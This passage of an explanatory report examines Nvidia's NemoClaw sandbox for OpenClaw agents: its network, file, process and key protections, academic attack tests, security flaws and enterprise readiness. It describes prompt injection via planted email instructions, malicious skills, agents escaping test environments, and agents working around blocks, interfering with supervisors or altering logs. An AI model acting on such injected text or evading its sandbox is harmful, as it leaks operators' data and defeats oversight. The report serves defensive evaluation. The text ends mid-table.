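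Because NemoClaw fixes the versions, updating it leaves existing sandboxes with their old copy of OpenClaw until the operator rebuilds them. Outdated copies were a large part of OpenClaw's trouble in February. A rebuild replaces the software but keeps the agent's whole home folder, including its memory, so a planted instruction saved there could survive. Since version 0.0.136, the installer and some other commands have sent Nvidia a record of completed operations unless the operator turns this off, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026). These records went to a test server until version 0.0.141, which switched them to Nvidia's production server.

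### The four layers of protection

To open a file or contact a website, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most of OpenShell's protection comes from having the kernel block certain requests, so it doesn't depend on the model understanding or following a rule.

| Layer | What it blocks | Main mechanism | Can it change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
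| Network | Connections to destinations that aren't on the approved list | A network namespace and a proxy | Yes |
| Filesystem | Changes to system files, and any access to folders that aren't listed | Landlock | No |
| Process | Attempts to gain administrator rights or interfere with other programs | An ordinary user account and seccomp | No |
| Inference | Model calls to unapproved providers, and direct access to the account key | The proxy and gateway | Yes |

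NVIDIA counts five layers in its security advice for NemoClaw, because it treats the checks on who may connect to the gateway as a separate layer.

#### Network

Linux can give a group of programs its own private view of the network, called a network namespace. Programs inside it can use only the connections set up there. OpenShell creates a namespace with a single connection, which leads to a proxy, a program that receives outgoing requests and forwards or blocks them. A malicious program can ignore ordinary proxy settings, but inside the namespace it can't bypass the proxy because it can't reach anything else.

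The proxy blocks every connection by default. It allows a connection only if a rule matches the destination, the port (a number that identifies the service at that destination) and the program making the request. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy identifies the program from the kernel's records, so a program can't just give a false name. The proxy also takes a digest of each program when it first encounters it, and refuses the connection if somebody later swaps in a different program under the same name.

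Rules can be even narrower. NemoClaw's ready-made rules for Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, let Homebrew's own programs download from one of GitHub's addresses but not upload to it. These rules give no access to other programs in the sandbox. By default, OpenShell records violations of such finer rules but doesn't block them, so whoever writes the rule has to turn on blocking.

#### Filesystem

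Landlock is a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can use, even if the user running the program has access to them. OpenShell gives it a list of folders the agent can read and a shorter list of those it can also change. According to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, which also covers file rules, the agent can write to its workspace, `/sandbox`, the folder for temporary files, and a couple of locations that terminal programs need. It can read the folders that hold programs and system settings, and Landlock blocks access to everything else.

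The operator's documents are outside the sandbox by default. On Linux, and on Windows through its built-in Linux system, the operator can share chosen folders as read-only, so an agent could summarise tax records but not delete them.

Landlock arrived in Linux kernel 5.13, released in 2021. On an older kernel, OpenShell by default starts the sandbox without these file restrictions and logs a serious warning, but the operator can set it to refuse instead.

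#### Process

Programs make requests to the Linux kernel through system calls, and a filter called seccomp lets the kernel refuse particular calls. OpenShell uses seccomp to block calls including those that could let a program read another program's memory, attach new disks or load code into the kernel. It also runs the agent as an ordinary user and rejects any configuration that would run it as root, the Linux administrator account.

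Such filters can break legitimate software. OpenShell blocks a call named `memfd_create`, which creates a file that exists only in memory, so a security scanner that searches the disk wouldn't find it. Until version 0.0.128, this block interfered with Deep Agents Code's first exchange with its model in interactive use. Nvidia fixed the problem without removing the block, which is encouraging because allowing the call would have been easier.

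#### Why some rules are fixed

The split in the table follows from where each rule operates. Landlock and seccomp restrictions attach to a running program, and Linux lets a program add restrictions but never remove them, so changing them means creating a new sandbox. If an agent could loosen them, so could an attacker who had taken over the agent. The proxy and the gateway hold the network and model rules outside the agent's reach, so the operator can change those rules at any time without restarting anything.

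OpenShell creates the network namespace first because that step needs administrator rights. It then gives up those rights, applies Landlock and finally switches on the full seccomp filter. All of this happens before the harness starts, so the program that launches it no longer has the privileges an attacker would want.

All of these are Linux features, so on a Mac the container software runs a small Linux system and the sandbox runs inside it. Nvidia lists Linux with Docker as its main tested setup, and Mac and Windows as tested with limitations.

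### A blocked download and what the operator sees

For example, an operator might ask OpenClaw to download a text file from `data.example.org` and summarise it. The site isn't on the approved list, and the agent uses a hosted model from Anthropic.

OpenClaw passes the request to the model, which responds with a command to run `curl`, a standard program for downloading files. The filesystem and process rules don't forbid this, so OpenClaw starts `curl` inside the sandbox. When `curl` tries to connect, it reaches the proxy, which checks for a rule that lets this program contact this site on this port. The proxy finds none and returns an error without forwarding the request to the website.

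An agent that doesn't know why a download failed may waste a lot of effort on workarounds. NemoClaw tries to prevent this by explaining the sandbox in the agent's instructions and asking the agent to report whether a failure came from the access rules, a timeout, a file restriction or some other cause. If this works, the operator gets a message saying, for example, that the sandbox blocked `data.example.org`.

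The blocked request also appears in OpenShell's terminal interface, a text-based control screen on the host. NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* lists what it shows:

- the site and port that the agent tried to reach
- the program that made the request, which is `curl` in this case
- the type of request and the exact path on the site, if OpenShell knows them.

For an encrypted connection, the proxy probably won't have the path. `curl` sends the proxy only the site and port when it requests a connection, and would send the path after the proxy had allowed the connection. The operator may therefore have to allow or block the whole site without seeing which file the agent is requesting.

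The operator selects the request and presses `a` to approve it or `x` to reject it. Pressing capital `A` approves all pending requests after one confirmation. If nobody is watching the screen, the site stays blocked, so an agent that needs a new site overnight may have to leave that part of the job until an operator is available.

Approval immediately adds the site to the sandbox's current rules. The agent then has to try again, because the proxy refused the first request instead of holding it. This time the proxy finds a matching rule and looks up the site's IP address. It still refuses the request if that address leads back to the machine itself or to the internal service where cloud servers can get login details. An ordinary public site passes this check, and `curl` saves the file in the agent's workspace.

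OpenClaw now calls the model again, this time with the text of the file. The model writes the summary, and OpenClaw passes it to the operator. If the model is hosted, this call sends the file's contents off the machine. The operator was asked only about the download, but had already allowed the contents to be sent by choosing Anthropic during installation.

The approval persists through restarts until the operator destroys the sandbox and creates a new one, although Nvidia's instructions describe it as lasting for "the current session". For an always-on agent, that could easily be months. During that time, `curl` can contact `data.example.org` without further approval, and it can send data there as well as fetch it unless the operator writes a narrower rule.

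Approvals don't change the baseline rules, so they don't carry over to the next sandbox. To keep access to the site permanently, an operator can add it to the policy file or apply one of NemoClaw's ready-made sets of rules, and can choose to allow only downloads at the same time.

### How the real key stays outside the sandbox

Both model calls in the example needed a key to the operator's Anthropic account. Normally a harness keeps the key in a file or in its own memory, where anyone who takes over the harness can copy it. OpenShell instead gives OpenClaw a placeholder, text that goes where the key would and is useless anywhere else.

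OpenClaw puts the placeholder in its request to Anthropic. OpenShell intercepts the request and checks that it has approved the destination, the program and the type of request for that key. It then replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. The reply comes back to OpenClaw, which never sees the key.

Encryption normally stops anything between a program and a server from reading or changing their messages. To make this possible for the proxy, OpenShell creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox. A certificate authority vouches for the identity of websites, and programs inside the sandbox are set to trust this one. The proxy can therefore present itself as Anthropic's server, decrypt the request, insert the key, and re-encrypt the request for the real server. Attackers use the same method to spy on people, but here the operator controls both ends. Decrypting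 requests also lets the proxy tell an upload from a download when a rule requires it.

If the fake weather skill that Koi found stealing OpenClaw's keys ran in NemoClaw, the proxy would block it from sending the key file to an unlisted address. Even if the file got out, it would contain a placeholder instead of the model key.

The same method protects the logins for many chat apps and the access tokens for outside services that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents tools. WhatsApp is an exception. Users link it by scanning a code with their phone, which creates login details that keep changing. NVIDIA keeps these details inside the sandbox so that the connection survives a rebuild, so anyone who controls a claw through WhatsApp still has a valuable login within the agent's reach.

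The placeholder stops people from stealing the key, but a hijacked agent can still use the key through OpenShell while it is running, and the operator would pay for the tokens.

### How model calls reach local and hosted models

Operators who want to keep their prompts on the machine can run a local model on the host with a program such as Ollama, if the machine has enough memory for a capable one. The agent's calls go through OpenShell whether the model is local or hosted. The details have changed a lot since March.

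According to the earliest documentation, NemoClaw sent all model calls to Nemotron 3 Super 120B on Nvidia's own servers. Nvidia soon added other providers. By the middle of the year, the options included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with several ways to run models locally.

The harness sent its model calls to `inference.local`, an address that exists only inside the sandbox. OpenShell intercepted them, added the key and forwarded them to the provider the operator had chosen. NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* called this "one managed inference route". The address was the same for every provider, so the operator could switch from a hosted model to a local one without changing it in OpenClaw.

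But all the sandboxes on one gateway shared that route. A user with a coding agent and an email agent might switch the email agent to a cheap model and find that the coding agent had switched too. In version 0.0.127, Nvidia added a warning listing the other sandboxes a change would affect.

Nvidia then began replacing the shared route. NemoClaw version 0.0.132 gave new sandboxes their own connection to Nvidia's hosted models, version 0.0.133 did the same for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenRouter, and version 0.0.136 extended it to many local and custom servers. Nvidia's release notes don't give dates, but the change began in September 2026 at the earliest, because it came shortly after the NemoClaw version that introduced OpenClaw 2026.9.2, and OpenClaw numbers its versions by year and month.

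The current edition of NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* describes the new design, in which the harness contacts the provider's real address, such as `api.anthropic.com`, using the placeholder. OpenShell checks the request and inserts the key as before, but each sandbox now has its own connection, so changing one agent's model doesn't affect the others. If the records of which connection belongs to which sandbox are missing or contradictory, NemoClaw stops instead of falling back on the shared route, which might send a private prompt meant for a local model to a hosted one.

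Sandboxes created before the change can keep `inference.local`, and new ones still use it in some cases, including for local models that run in Nvidia's NIM containers. OpenShell's security guide still warns operators not to add a model company's address to the ordinary list of approved sites, because an agent with a stolen key could then use it there.

Nvidia's hosted service still uses an Nvidia model by default. Since version 0.0.137, that default has been Nemotron 3.5 Super VL for new OpenClaw and Hermes sandboxes, though operators can choose another model.

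### The model router, and what replaced it

For much of the year, NemoClaw also had an optional model router, which chose a model for each request to avoid paying for a large model when a smaller one would do. Nvidia marked the feature as experimental.

The router ran on the host and used a very small language model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to read each request. It predicted how likely each available model was to handle the request correctly, then picked the cheapest one whose predicted accuracy was close enough to the best. A setting called tolerance defined "close enough". In symbols, if *p* is a model's predicted accuracy and *t* is the tolerance, a model qualified when

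*p* ≥ *p*(best) − *t*

The default tolerance was 0.20, or 20 percentage points. If the best model has a predicted accuracy of 90% on a request, any model at 70% or above qualifies, so a cheaper model at 72% would handle it. On a harder request, the best model might still be at 90% but the cheaper one at only 65%. The request would then go to the best model, because the 25-point gap exceeds the tolerance. These accuracies are illustrative, but the rule and the three tolerance values below come from NVIDIA.

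| Tolerance | Cheaper model 18 points behind | Cheaper model 25 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Best model | Best model |
| 0.20 (default) | Cheaper model | Best model |
| 1.0 | Cheaper model | Cheaper model |

The default seems lenient toward the cheaper model. In the first case, 100 similar requests would produce about 28 wrong answers instead of 10. The two models in Nvidia's default pool were Nemotron 3 Nano, at $0.05 per million input tokens, and Nemotron 3 Super, at $0.10. An agent that read 100 million tokens in a month would save at most $5 on input, and one serious mistake could cost more than that. A router would be much easier to justify if the pool included an expensive frontier model, and operators could edit the pool.

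Nvidia retired the model router in version 0.0.143. That release also introduced OpenClaw 2026.10.5, so it dates from October 2026 or later. Nvidia's product page still advertises "a model router that gives you the best of both" local and cloud models.

Nvidia's newer work on this uses Switchyard, a separate program that Nvidia's *Switchyard (Experimental)* describes as a "routing decision engine". One of its methods, covered in Nvidia's *Stage-Router Routing*, chooses a model based on how far the agent has got with its job. It can use a capable model while the agent is exploring a problem or recovering from an error, and a cheaper one for routine steps. This suits agents better than judging each request in isolation, since a short message such as "try again" may be trivial or may come in the middle of a difficult repair.

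So far NemoClaw has added Switchyard only for Hermes. Version 0.0.140 introduced Switchyard in a disabled state, and the next version added settings for adaptive routing. OpenClaw users can still save money by switching to a cheaper model themselves. On the newer connections, they can do this without rebuilding the sandbox.

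## How much of the risk does NemoClaw remove?

NemoClaw protects the operator's computer much better than it protects the accounts and data that the operator gives the agent. NemoClaw makes it hard for malware or a confused agent to reach the rest of the machine, but an agent with access to email can still send the wrong email. NemoClaw has also had security flaws.

### Why Nvidia enforces the rules from outside

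OpenClaw's own safety settings run in the same program as the agent, so an attacker who takes over that program may be able to switch them off. Nvidia puts the rules where the agent can't change them. In a promotional article, NVIDIA (2026) claims that "even a prompt-injected agent cannot relax its own policy". This is a good argument, because even if a malicious email manipulates the model, the kernel and the proxy will keep applying the same rules.

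The article also described OpenClaw's settings folder as immutable, which is out of date. NVIDIA's current guide, *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, says the agent can change that folder, which holds its chat and model settings. It tells operators to rely on OpenShell's access rules and key handling instead.

A sandbox restricts where an agent can act, but it doesn't check whether an allowed action is wise. If an agent answers one client's email and attaches another client's contract, the proxy handles the message like any other reply, because both are permitted requests to the same mail service.

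### What two tests found

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) reports that 11 of 16 attacks worked on NemoClaw, compared with all 16 on OpenClaw. Researchers from TU Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tried each attack on four agents, including these two, in spring 2026. They used the recommended default settings wherever possible and restored a clean virtual machine before every test. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. They checked the result by monitoring the machine's kernel, for example for a change to a protected file, rather than relying on the agent's account.

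| What the attacks targeted | Attacks tried | Worked on OpenClaw | Worked on NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unapproved commands or code | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The system around the agent | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Contact with the outside world | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 | 2 | 2 |

NemoClaw stopped attempts to collect stored passwords and to change the agent's code or configuration. It also stopped the agent from fetching arbitrary web pages, but not from messaging people it had no reason to contact. Three of the 11 successful attacks involved several people sharing one agent, so they matter less if only one person uses the agent, as Nvidia intends.

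Two rival agents, IronClaw and Nanobot, did better, partly because they have fewer features. Seven attacks succeeded against each. Four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, and one didn't apply to Nanobot.

NemoClaw appeared to help very little in a larger test, but the test probably missed its main protections. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 adversarial tasks with five leading models on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a security-focused variant of OpenClaw. They planted fake passwords in the agent's workspace, and a program checked whether these leaked into places such as the agent's replies, outgoing messages or logs. For prompt injection, the program checked whether the agent had followed instructions in a document instead of the user's. The table shows the average attack success rate across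 the five models.

| Type of attack | Tasks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills and plugins | 100 | 68.0% | 64.2% | 24.8% |
| Tampering with memory or settings | 60 | 55.7% | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Leaks of passwords and keys | 146 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 30.5% |
| Prompt injection in documents | 100 | 53.6% | 51.6% | 45.0% |
| All tasks | 406 | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

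The choice of model affected the attack success rate far more than the choice between OpenClaw and NemoClaw. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 69.7% of the time on both. With Claude Opus 4.6, they succeeded 21.9% of the time on OpenClaw and 20.2% on NemoClaw.

However, the researchers simulated Google's online services inside the test container to avoid sending real traffic, so NemoClaw's network rules had little to block. They also say NemoClaw's only addition was to run the gateway and the agent's tools under separate user accounts. According to Nvidia's current guide, that arrangement requires running the software outside OpenShell, so the team may have tested NemoClaw without its sandbox. One author lists an affiliation with Nvidia, so the test isn't fully independent, although the result is unfavorable to the company.

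SeClaw's lead comes partly from supporting fewer features. Some skills include a plugin, which is code that runs inside OpenClaw itself, so the model has no chance to refuse. All 20 attacks using malicious plugins succeeded on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was used. They all failed on SeClaw because it doesn't load such plugins.

Both tests used versions from the spring, and Nvidia has changed NemoClaw a great deal since, not all for the better. Pirch and colleagues couldn't alter the agent's configuration, but their test came before Nvidia's guide described the settings folder as changeable.

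### Five threats, one by one

#### A malicious skill

Inside NemoClaw, malware like the kind Koi found on ClawHub can't reach the passwords and crypto wallets on the operator's computer or send data to an unapproved site.

But most of the skills Koi found relied on the user to install the malware. If the user installs it on their own computer, NemoClaw doesn't protect them, because the malware runs outside the sandbox.

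NemoClaw doesn't check a skill's contents before the agent installs it, according to Niu and colleagues. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists ClawHub among the sites a new sandbox could reach by default in April. Once installed, a malicious skill can read the workspace and use approved sites. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, one skill could also read another's private data and overwrite the agent's memory, which survives a rebuild.

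#### Prompt injection

NemoClaw does nothing to stop a model from following instructions planted in an email. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that NemoClaw's design doesn't separate instructions from data or track how information moves between tools.

However, NemoClaw can limit the consequences. If a planted line tells the agent to upload recent invoices to an unknown website, the proxy blocks the upload. But if the line tells the agent to email them to a stranger, the email goes out, because the operator's usual mail service is on the approved list and the proxy doesn't check who the recipient is.

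If the mail service uses separate requests for reading and sending, the operator can reduce this risk with a rule that allows only reading. Nvidia's ready-made Outlook rules simply give the agent access to email.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) recommends keeping private files and logins out of the sandbox, so that a manipulated agent can't reach anything worth stealing. That works for an agent that compares holiday prices, but not for an email assistant, which needs access to the user's private messages.

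#### A leaked key

NemoClaw deals with this threat best, because the agent holds only placeholders for the keys that OpenShell manages. Pirch and colleagues managed to collect credentials from OpenClaw but not from NemoClaw.

The protection doesn't cover a password that the operator pastes into a chat or saves in the workspace. NemoClaw scans for secrets when the agent uses its tools, but NVIDIA acknowledges that the scanners miss encoded secrets and anything a program writes directly to disk. WhatsApp logins also remain inside the sandbox.

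#### An honest mistake

Suppose the operator asks the agent to delete some old drafts, and it misunderstands and deletes every document it can find. If OpenClaw is running directly on the operator's computer, it could delete the operator's own files. Inside NemoClaw, the damage is limited to the sandbox and any accounts the agent can use.

Those accounts may hold what the operator cares about most. The ready-made rules for GitHub let the agent change code projects as well as read them, and NVIDIA warns that allowing deletion requests there would let it delete whole projects. Read-only rules would prevent this, but the agent then couldn't do any of the tidying up the operator wanted. Access rules also can't recall an email sent to the wrong person.

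#### A model that goes beyond its instructions

A model can also cause harm by pursuing its task too hard, even without an attacker or a misunderstanding. For example, it might try to get around a block on a website. In 2026, agents at several AI laboratories left supposedly isolated test environments.

NemoClaw's rules still apply if the agent tries another program or a different address. But a capable model may try many more ways around them than a careless one, so small gaps in the sandbox matter more. On Linux, the sandbox shares the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let the agent escape.

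NemoClaw also leaves gaps inside the sandbox. The agent runs under the same user account as the software that supervises it there, and NVIDIA warns that the agent could therefore interfere with that software or imitate it. NemoClaw's health checks confirm that a service is responding, but not which program is behind it. Pirch and colleagues also altered the agent's log files, so an operator shouldn't rely on them alone to reconstruct what happened.

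Every test by the two teams involved an attacker, so neither team measured how well NemoClaw protects against an overzealous model. The case for NemoClaw against this threat is based on its design.

### Approval fatigue and broad permissions

Pirch and colleagues warn that users tire of constant permission requests and tend to grant more access than a task needs. NemoClaw is vulnerable to both problems. Its approval screen shows which site the agent wants to reach, but usually not what it will send there, so even a careful operator has little information to judge the request. Some sites also host files for thousands of other companies, and if the operator approves one of those, the agent can fetch anything on it.

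It is hard to fix one problem without making the other worse, because NemoClaw can ask less often only if the operator allows more in advance. NVIDIA offers several starting points, called tiers:

- Restricted adds no ready-made rules for outside services. NVIDIA recommends it for always-on assistants that need little outside access.
- Balanced, the default, opens the main download sites for Python and JavaScript packages, Homebrew software and AI models. NVIDIA warns that packages from these sites may contain malicious code.
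- Personal lets any program in the sandbox contact almost any address through the two standard web ports, without asking again.

An operator who accepts the default therefore gets looser rules than NVIDIA recommends for many always-on assistants. The Personal tier removes most of the network protection but keeps the limits on files and processes. NVIDIA says to use this tier only with trusted prompts and data, which rules out letting the agent browse unfamiliar websites.

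Human approval can help a lot if people make good decisions. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) describes 47 adversarial scenarios run on OpenClaw. Depending on the model, the agent resisted between 17% and 83% of them, and adding an approval layer raised the best result to 91.5%. But the researchers left trials with real operators for future work, so the 91.5% figure doesn't show how well a person would judge requests after reviewing dozens in a day.

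NVIDIA advises writing a permanent but narrow rule for any site that the operator keeps approving. This should reduce both problems, but writing one takes more skill than pressing a key.

### Huang's two-of-three rule

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman says that NemoClaw "makes sure that it's secure", and Huang replies, "We give you two out of three rights." Huang says an agent can access sensitive information, execute code and communicate externally, and that Nvidia could keep things safe by allowing "two out of those three capabilities at any time, but not all three". Companies could then restrict those two further with their existing access rules.

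Similar rules already existed. Google's Chromium browser team has long had a "Rule of 2", under which code may do any two of the following, but not all three: handle untrustworthy input, use an unsafe programming language, or run with high privileges. In June 2025 *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the developer Simon Willison, warned against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, drew on both and advised human supervision for any agent that needs all three of the powers it lists.

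| Power | Willison, 2025 | Meta, 2025 | Huang, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside communication | Yes | Yes, grouped with making changes | Yes |
| Running code | No | Only as one way of making changes | Yes |

Huang's version leaves out untrusted content, so it is weaker against prompt injection. An agent that can read and send email but can't run code has only two of his three powers, yet it could still follow an instruction planted in an email and forward invoices. Under Willison's rule, the same agent has all three, because anyone can send it an email.

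Huang's other two combinations are safer. An agent that can read private data and run code but can't communicate with the outside could ruin files, but it would have trouble leaking them if it uses a local model. A hosted model receives whatever the agent reads. An agent that can run code and communicate but has no private data could waste money or bother strangers, but it would have few secrets to leak.

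An OpenClaw assistant can follow Huang's rule and still be useful. For example, it could clear an inbox with fixed tools for reading, archiving and replying, without running any other code. But the operator would lose the many skills that come with scripts.

Willison's rule is harder to follow because an inbox already contains both private data and untrusted content. The assistant would have to give up sending messages, perhaps writing drafts for the operator to check instead. That would still save time, but the assistant couldn't handle everything overnight on its own.

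Huang's words "at any time" also suggest that an agent could have different powers at different stages. It might read the mail first, then lose access to the mailbox before it can send anything. But the mail it read would still be in its context or memory, so the operator would need separate agents or a reliable way to clear everything between stages.

NemoClaw doesn't appear to enforce the rule. NVIDIA's guide describes controls on sites, files, programs and keys, but no setting that limits an agent to two of the three powers. A normal sandbox can already run code and communicate with approved services, and NemoClaw lets an operator add the ready-made Outlook rules, which give it access to private data too. Huang said "We give you two out of three rights," but customers have to set up that limit themselves.

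### Security flaws in NemoClaw

On 25 August 2026, Nvidia disclosed a flaw in how NemoClaw for Linux set up the server for local models (CVE-2026-65105 in the public catalogue of software flaws). The server didn't require a login, so an outsider could use it without permission. Nvidia says the flaw affects versions up to 0.0.25 and could let an attacker obtain information or make the server unavailable. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reported the patch two days after the disclosure.

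OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1 out of 10, which counts as high. In August it wasn't on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Version 0.0.25 was probably months old by then, because the project had reached 0.0.18 in the spring and was past 0.0.120 by the autumn. People who updated regularly may have had the fix before they heard about the problem.

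The official rating gives the flaw no impact on integrity, meaning that it wouldn't let an attacker change anything. But *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026), which credits the discovery to the firm Oasis Security, says an attacker could take full control of the model server and secretly plant instructions in the model itself. If this is right, an integrity rating of "none" is hard to defend. Under the standard scoring formula, a high integrity impact would raise the score to 8.8.

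The sandbox couldn't have prevented this because the model server was outside it. Planted instructions could then influence the agent every time it called the model, although OpenShell would still limit what the agent could do. The flaw affected people who ran models locally, often because they wanted more privacy.

Nvidia disclosed at least five other NemoClaw flaws on the same day. One of them, described in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Linux Install Script Lacks Integrity, May Allow Code Exec* (2026), was in installation scripts that downloaded code without checking that nobody had altered it. This is embarrassing for a product that makes a point of verifying its blueprint. The other flaws involved:

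- the installation process, which could run untrusted code, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw InstaExec* (2026)
- weak login checks in a tool for remote access, covered in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Linux Remote-Access Helper Weak Auth Vulnerability* (2026)
- the Telegram connection, where an attacker could run commands, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw OS Cmd Injection via Telegram Bridge (CVE-2026-65096)* (2026)
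- stored credentials, which NVIDIA described as "insufficiently protected".

The last of these shows that moving keys out of the agent's reach helps only if their new location is secure. OpenShell needed updates too. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists multiple versions of both NemoClaw and OpenShell as vulnerable.

NemoClaw had milder problems in the spring. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050644* (2026) describes a medium-severity flaw that exposed system information while NemoClaw was setting up a sandbox. Another, in Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050643* (2026), could make NemoClaw send requests to addresses it should have refused. The UAE Cyber Security Council advised users to update to versions 0.0.13 and 0.0.18 or later, which fixed the early flaws.

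That makes at least eight disclosed flaws in NemoClaw by the end of August. OpenClaw had more than 130 in 2026 by the time Niu and colleagues wrote their paper, published in June. NemoClaw looks better on this count, but OpenClaw is much more widely used and has had far more attention from people looking for flaws.

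## Is NemoClaw ready for companies to use?

A company can use NemoClaw today for a small trial or as a starting point for its own software. It isn't ready to run agents for a whole workforce, because it lacks most of the tools an IT department would need to manage hundreds of them. Nvidia is frank about this in its technical documentation, but much less so in its marketing.

### "Now it's enterprise ready"

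The day after the launch, Quartz quoted Huang as saying, "Now it's enterprise ready." VentureBeat similarly called NemoClaw "an enterprise wrapper" with the components a security-conscious organisation needs before it gives an agent access to important systems. In June, NVIDIA supported its "enterprise-grade" label by promising audit trails and controls over where a company's data goes.

Nvidia is more modest in its guidance to the staff who deal with customers. *NemoClaw Enterprise Readiness and Admin Capability Guidance* states that NemoClaw is "not a hardened, multi-tenant enterprise control plane". A control plane is the central system from which administrators manage many machines and users. The guidance tells staff to describe NemoClaw as a reference stack in active development, and to check with the people who build it before promising a customer any feature.

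Nvidia has also been inconsistent about whether NemoClaw is finished. On 29 May, NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* (2026) described both NemoClaw and OpenShell as early previews. Three days later, NVIDIA (2026) announced in a press release that NemoClaw was "available now" and kept the early-preview label only for OpenShell.

Nvidia's marketing and documentation also conflict on hardware. Nvidia advertises NemoClaw for PCs with its GeForce RTX graphics cards. But Nvidia's *Platform Support and Launch Claims* lists those cards on Linux as "deferred", a status that comes with the instruction "Do not claim as supported." Someone with such a PC can still run NemoClaw with a hosted model, but Nvidia hasn't finished testing the full installation with a model running on the card.

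"Ready" suggests that a company could install NemoClaw and start using it, and Nvidia's own assessment doesn't support that. Huang's remark is easier to defend as a comparison with OpenClaw alone, which many IT departments would have refused outright. NemoClaw removed some of their reasons for refusing.

### What Nvidia's readiness tables show

The guidance grades 24 capabilities. Fourteen are mostly about running agents on one machine, and ten are about administering them across a company.

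| Nvidia's status | Running agents | Company-wide administration | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 6 | 0 | Blocking unlisted sites, switching models, keeping model keys outside the sandbox |
| Supported with caveats | 7 | 1 | Updates, session records, several agents on one machine |
| Manual | 0 | 4 | Managing many machines, distributing rules, collecting audit records |
| Owned by OpenShell or the model provider | 1 | 2 | Spending limits, keeping the service running if a gateway fails |
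| Planned | 0 | 1 | Single sign-on |
| Out of scope | 0 | 2 | Role-based access, tenant isolation |

NemoClaw does reasonably well in the first column of numbers, but some of the caveats could surprise a company. Sandboxes on the same machine can conflict if they use the same network port. After a server restarts, the agents may stay offline until someone follows a recovery procedure. NemoClaw tries to limit how many processes an agent can start, but a company that needs a firm limit has to set one in its container software.

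Nvidia rates nothing in the second column as fully supported. The two "out of scope" entries, role-based access and tenant isolation, matter most because Nvidia doesn't intend to add them to NemoClaw. A company that needs either will have to get it elsewhere. Single sign-on may arrive in a later version.

### Why companies want the missing controls

With single sign-on, an employee uses one company account for every program. IT departments value it mostly because, when someone leaves, they can close that account and shut the person out of everything. This is more urgent with an agent, which may hold months of memory and have access to the company's mail. OpenClaw's dashboard instead relies on pairing with particular devices, and Hermes accepts anyone with the right secret token, but neither checks whether the user still works at the company.

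Role-based access control gives people different permissions depending on their job. An employee might be able to give an agent work and a support technician might be able to restart it, while only the security team could change which websites it can reach. NemoClaw has one kind of operator, who can do all of these things.

Tenant isolation keeps groups that share a system, such as the personnel and sales departments, from seeing one another's data. NemoClaw puts each agent in its own sandbox, but Nvidia doesn't offer it as a way to separate people who share a machine but don't trust each other. Whoever operates the machine controls every sandbox on it. Pirch and colleagues' attacks on shared agents suggest that putting everyone on a single agent would be worse.

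A central audit record lets a security team search every agent's activity at once instead of checking each machine. If a customer list turned up on a strange website, for example, the team could search for that site's address. Large companies usually send such records to a monitoring system that also raises alerts. OpenClaw records each session inside NemoClaw, so Nvidia's promise of audit trails has some basis, but someone has to export the records from each sandbox by hand. Deep Agents Code doesn't export session logs. It can send traces to a collector that the company runs, but the traces may contain confidential prompts, and the agent keeps working even if they don't arrive.

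Spending limits matter because an always-on agent can run up a bill while no one is watching. NemoClaw doesn't measure or cap what an agent spends on tokens. Nvidia tells companies to set a limit with the model provider instead. This is sensible because the provider can cut off an agent whatever has gone wrong on the company's side.

### A firm with 200 employees

Suppose a firm wants to give each of its 200 employees an OpenClaw agent that uses a hosted model and takes instructions over Slack. If the employees shouldn't be able to see each other's data, the safest arrangement within Nvidia's assumptions is to give each person a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can run alongside many others on a large server. At NemoClaw's minimum requirements, 200 virtual machines would need 800 processor cores, 1.6 terabytes of memory and 4 terabytes of disk space. The firm could need far fewer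 cores, because the agents would be idle much of the time and could share them.

Someone then has to decide which websites the agents may reach. If each agent asks for two new sites a day, the firm has to answer 400 requests a day across 200 separate approval screens. It could let employees approve their own agents' requests, but that would make them operators, who can also loosen the rules on those agents. If a small IT team kept that power, it would probably end up approving requests without reading them. The practical answer is to work out in advance which sites each job needs and refuse most of the rest.

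The firm also needs 200 separate Slack bots, because two sandboxes that share a bot's login disconnect each other and lose messages. Microsoft Teams would be worse, because NemoClaw supports it only experimentally and Teams needs a public web address leading to each sandbox.

| Job | What NemoClaw provides | What the firm has to build or buy |
|---|---|---|
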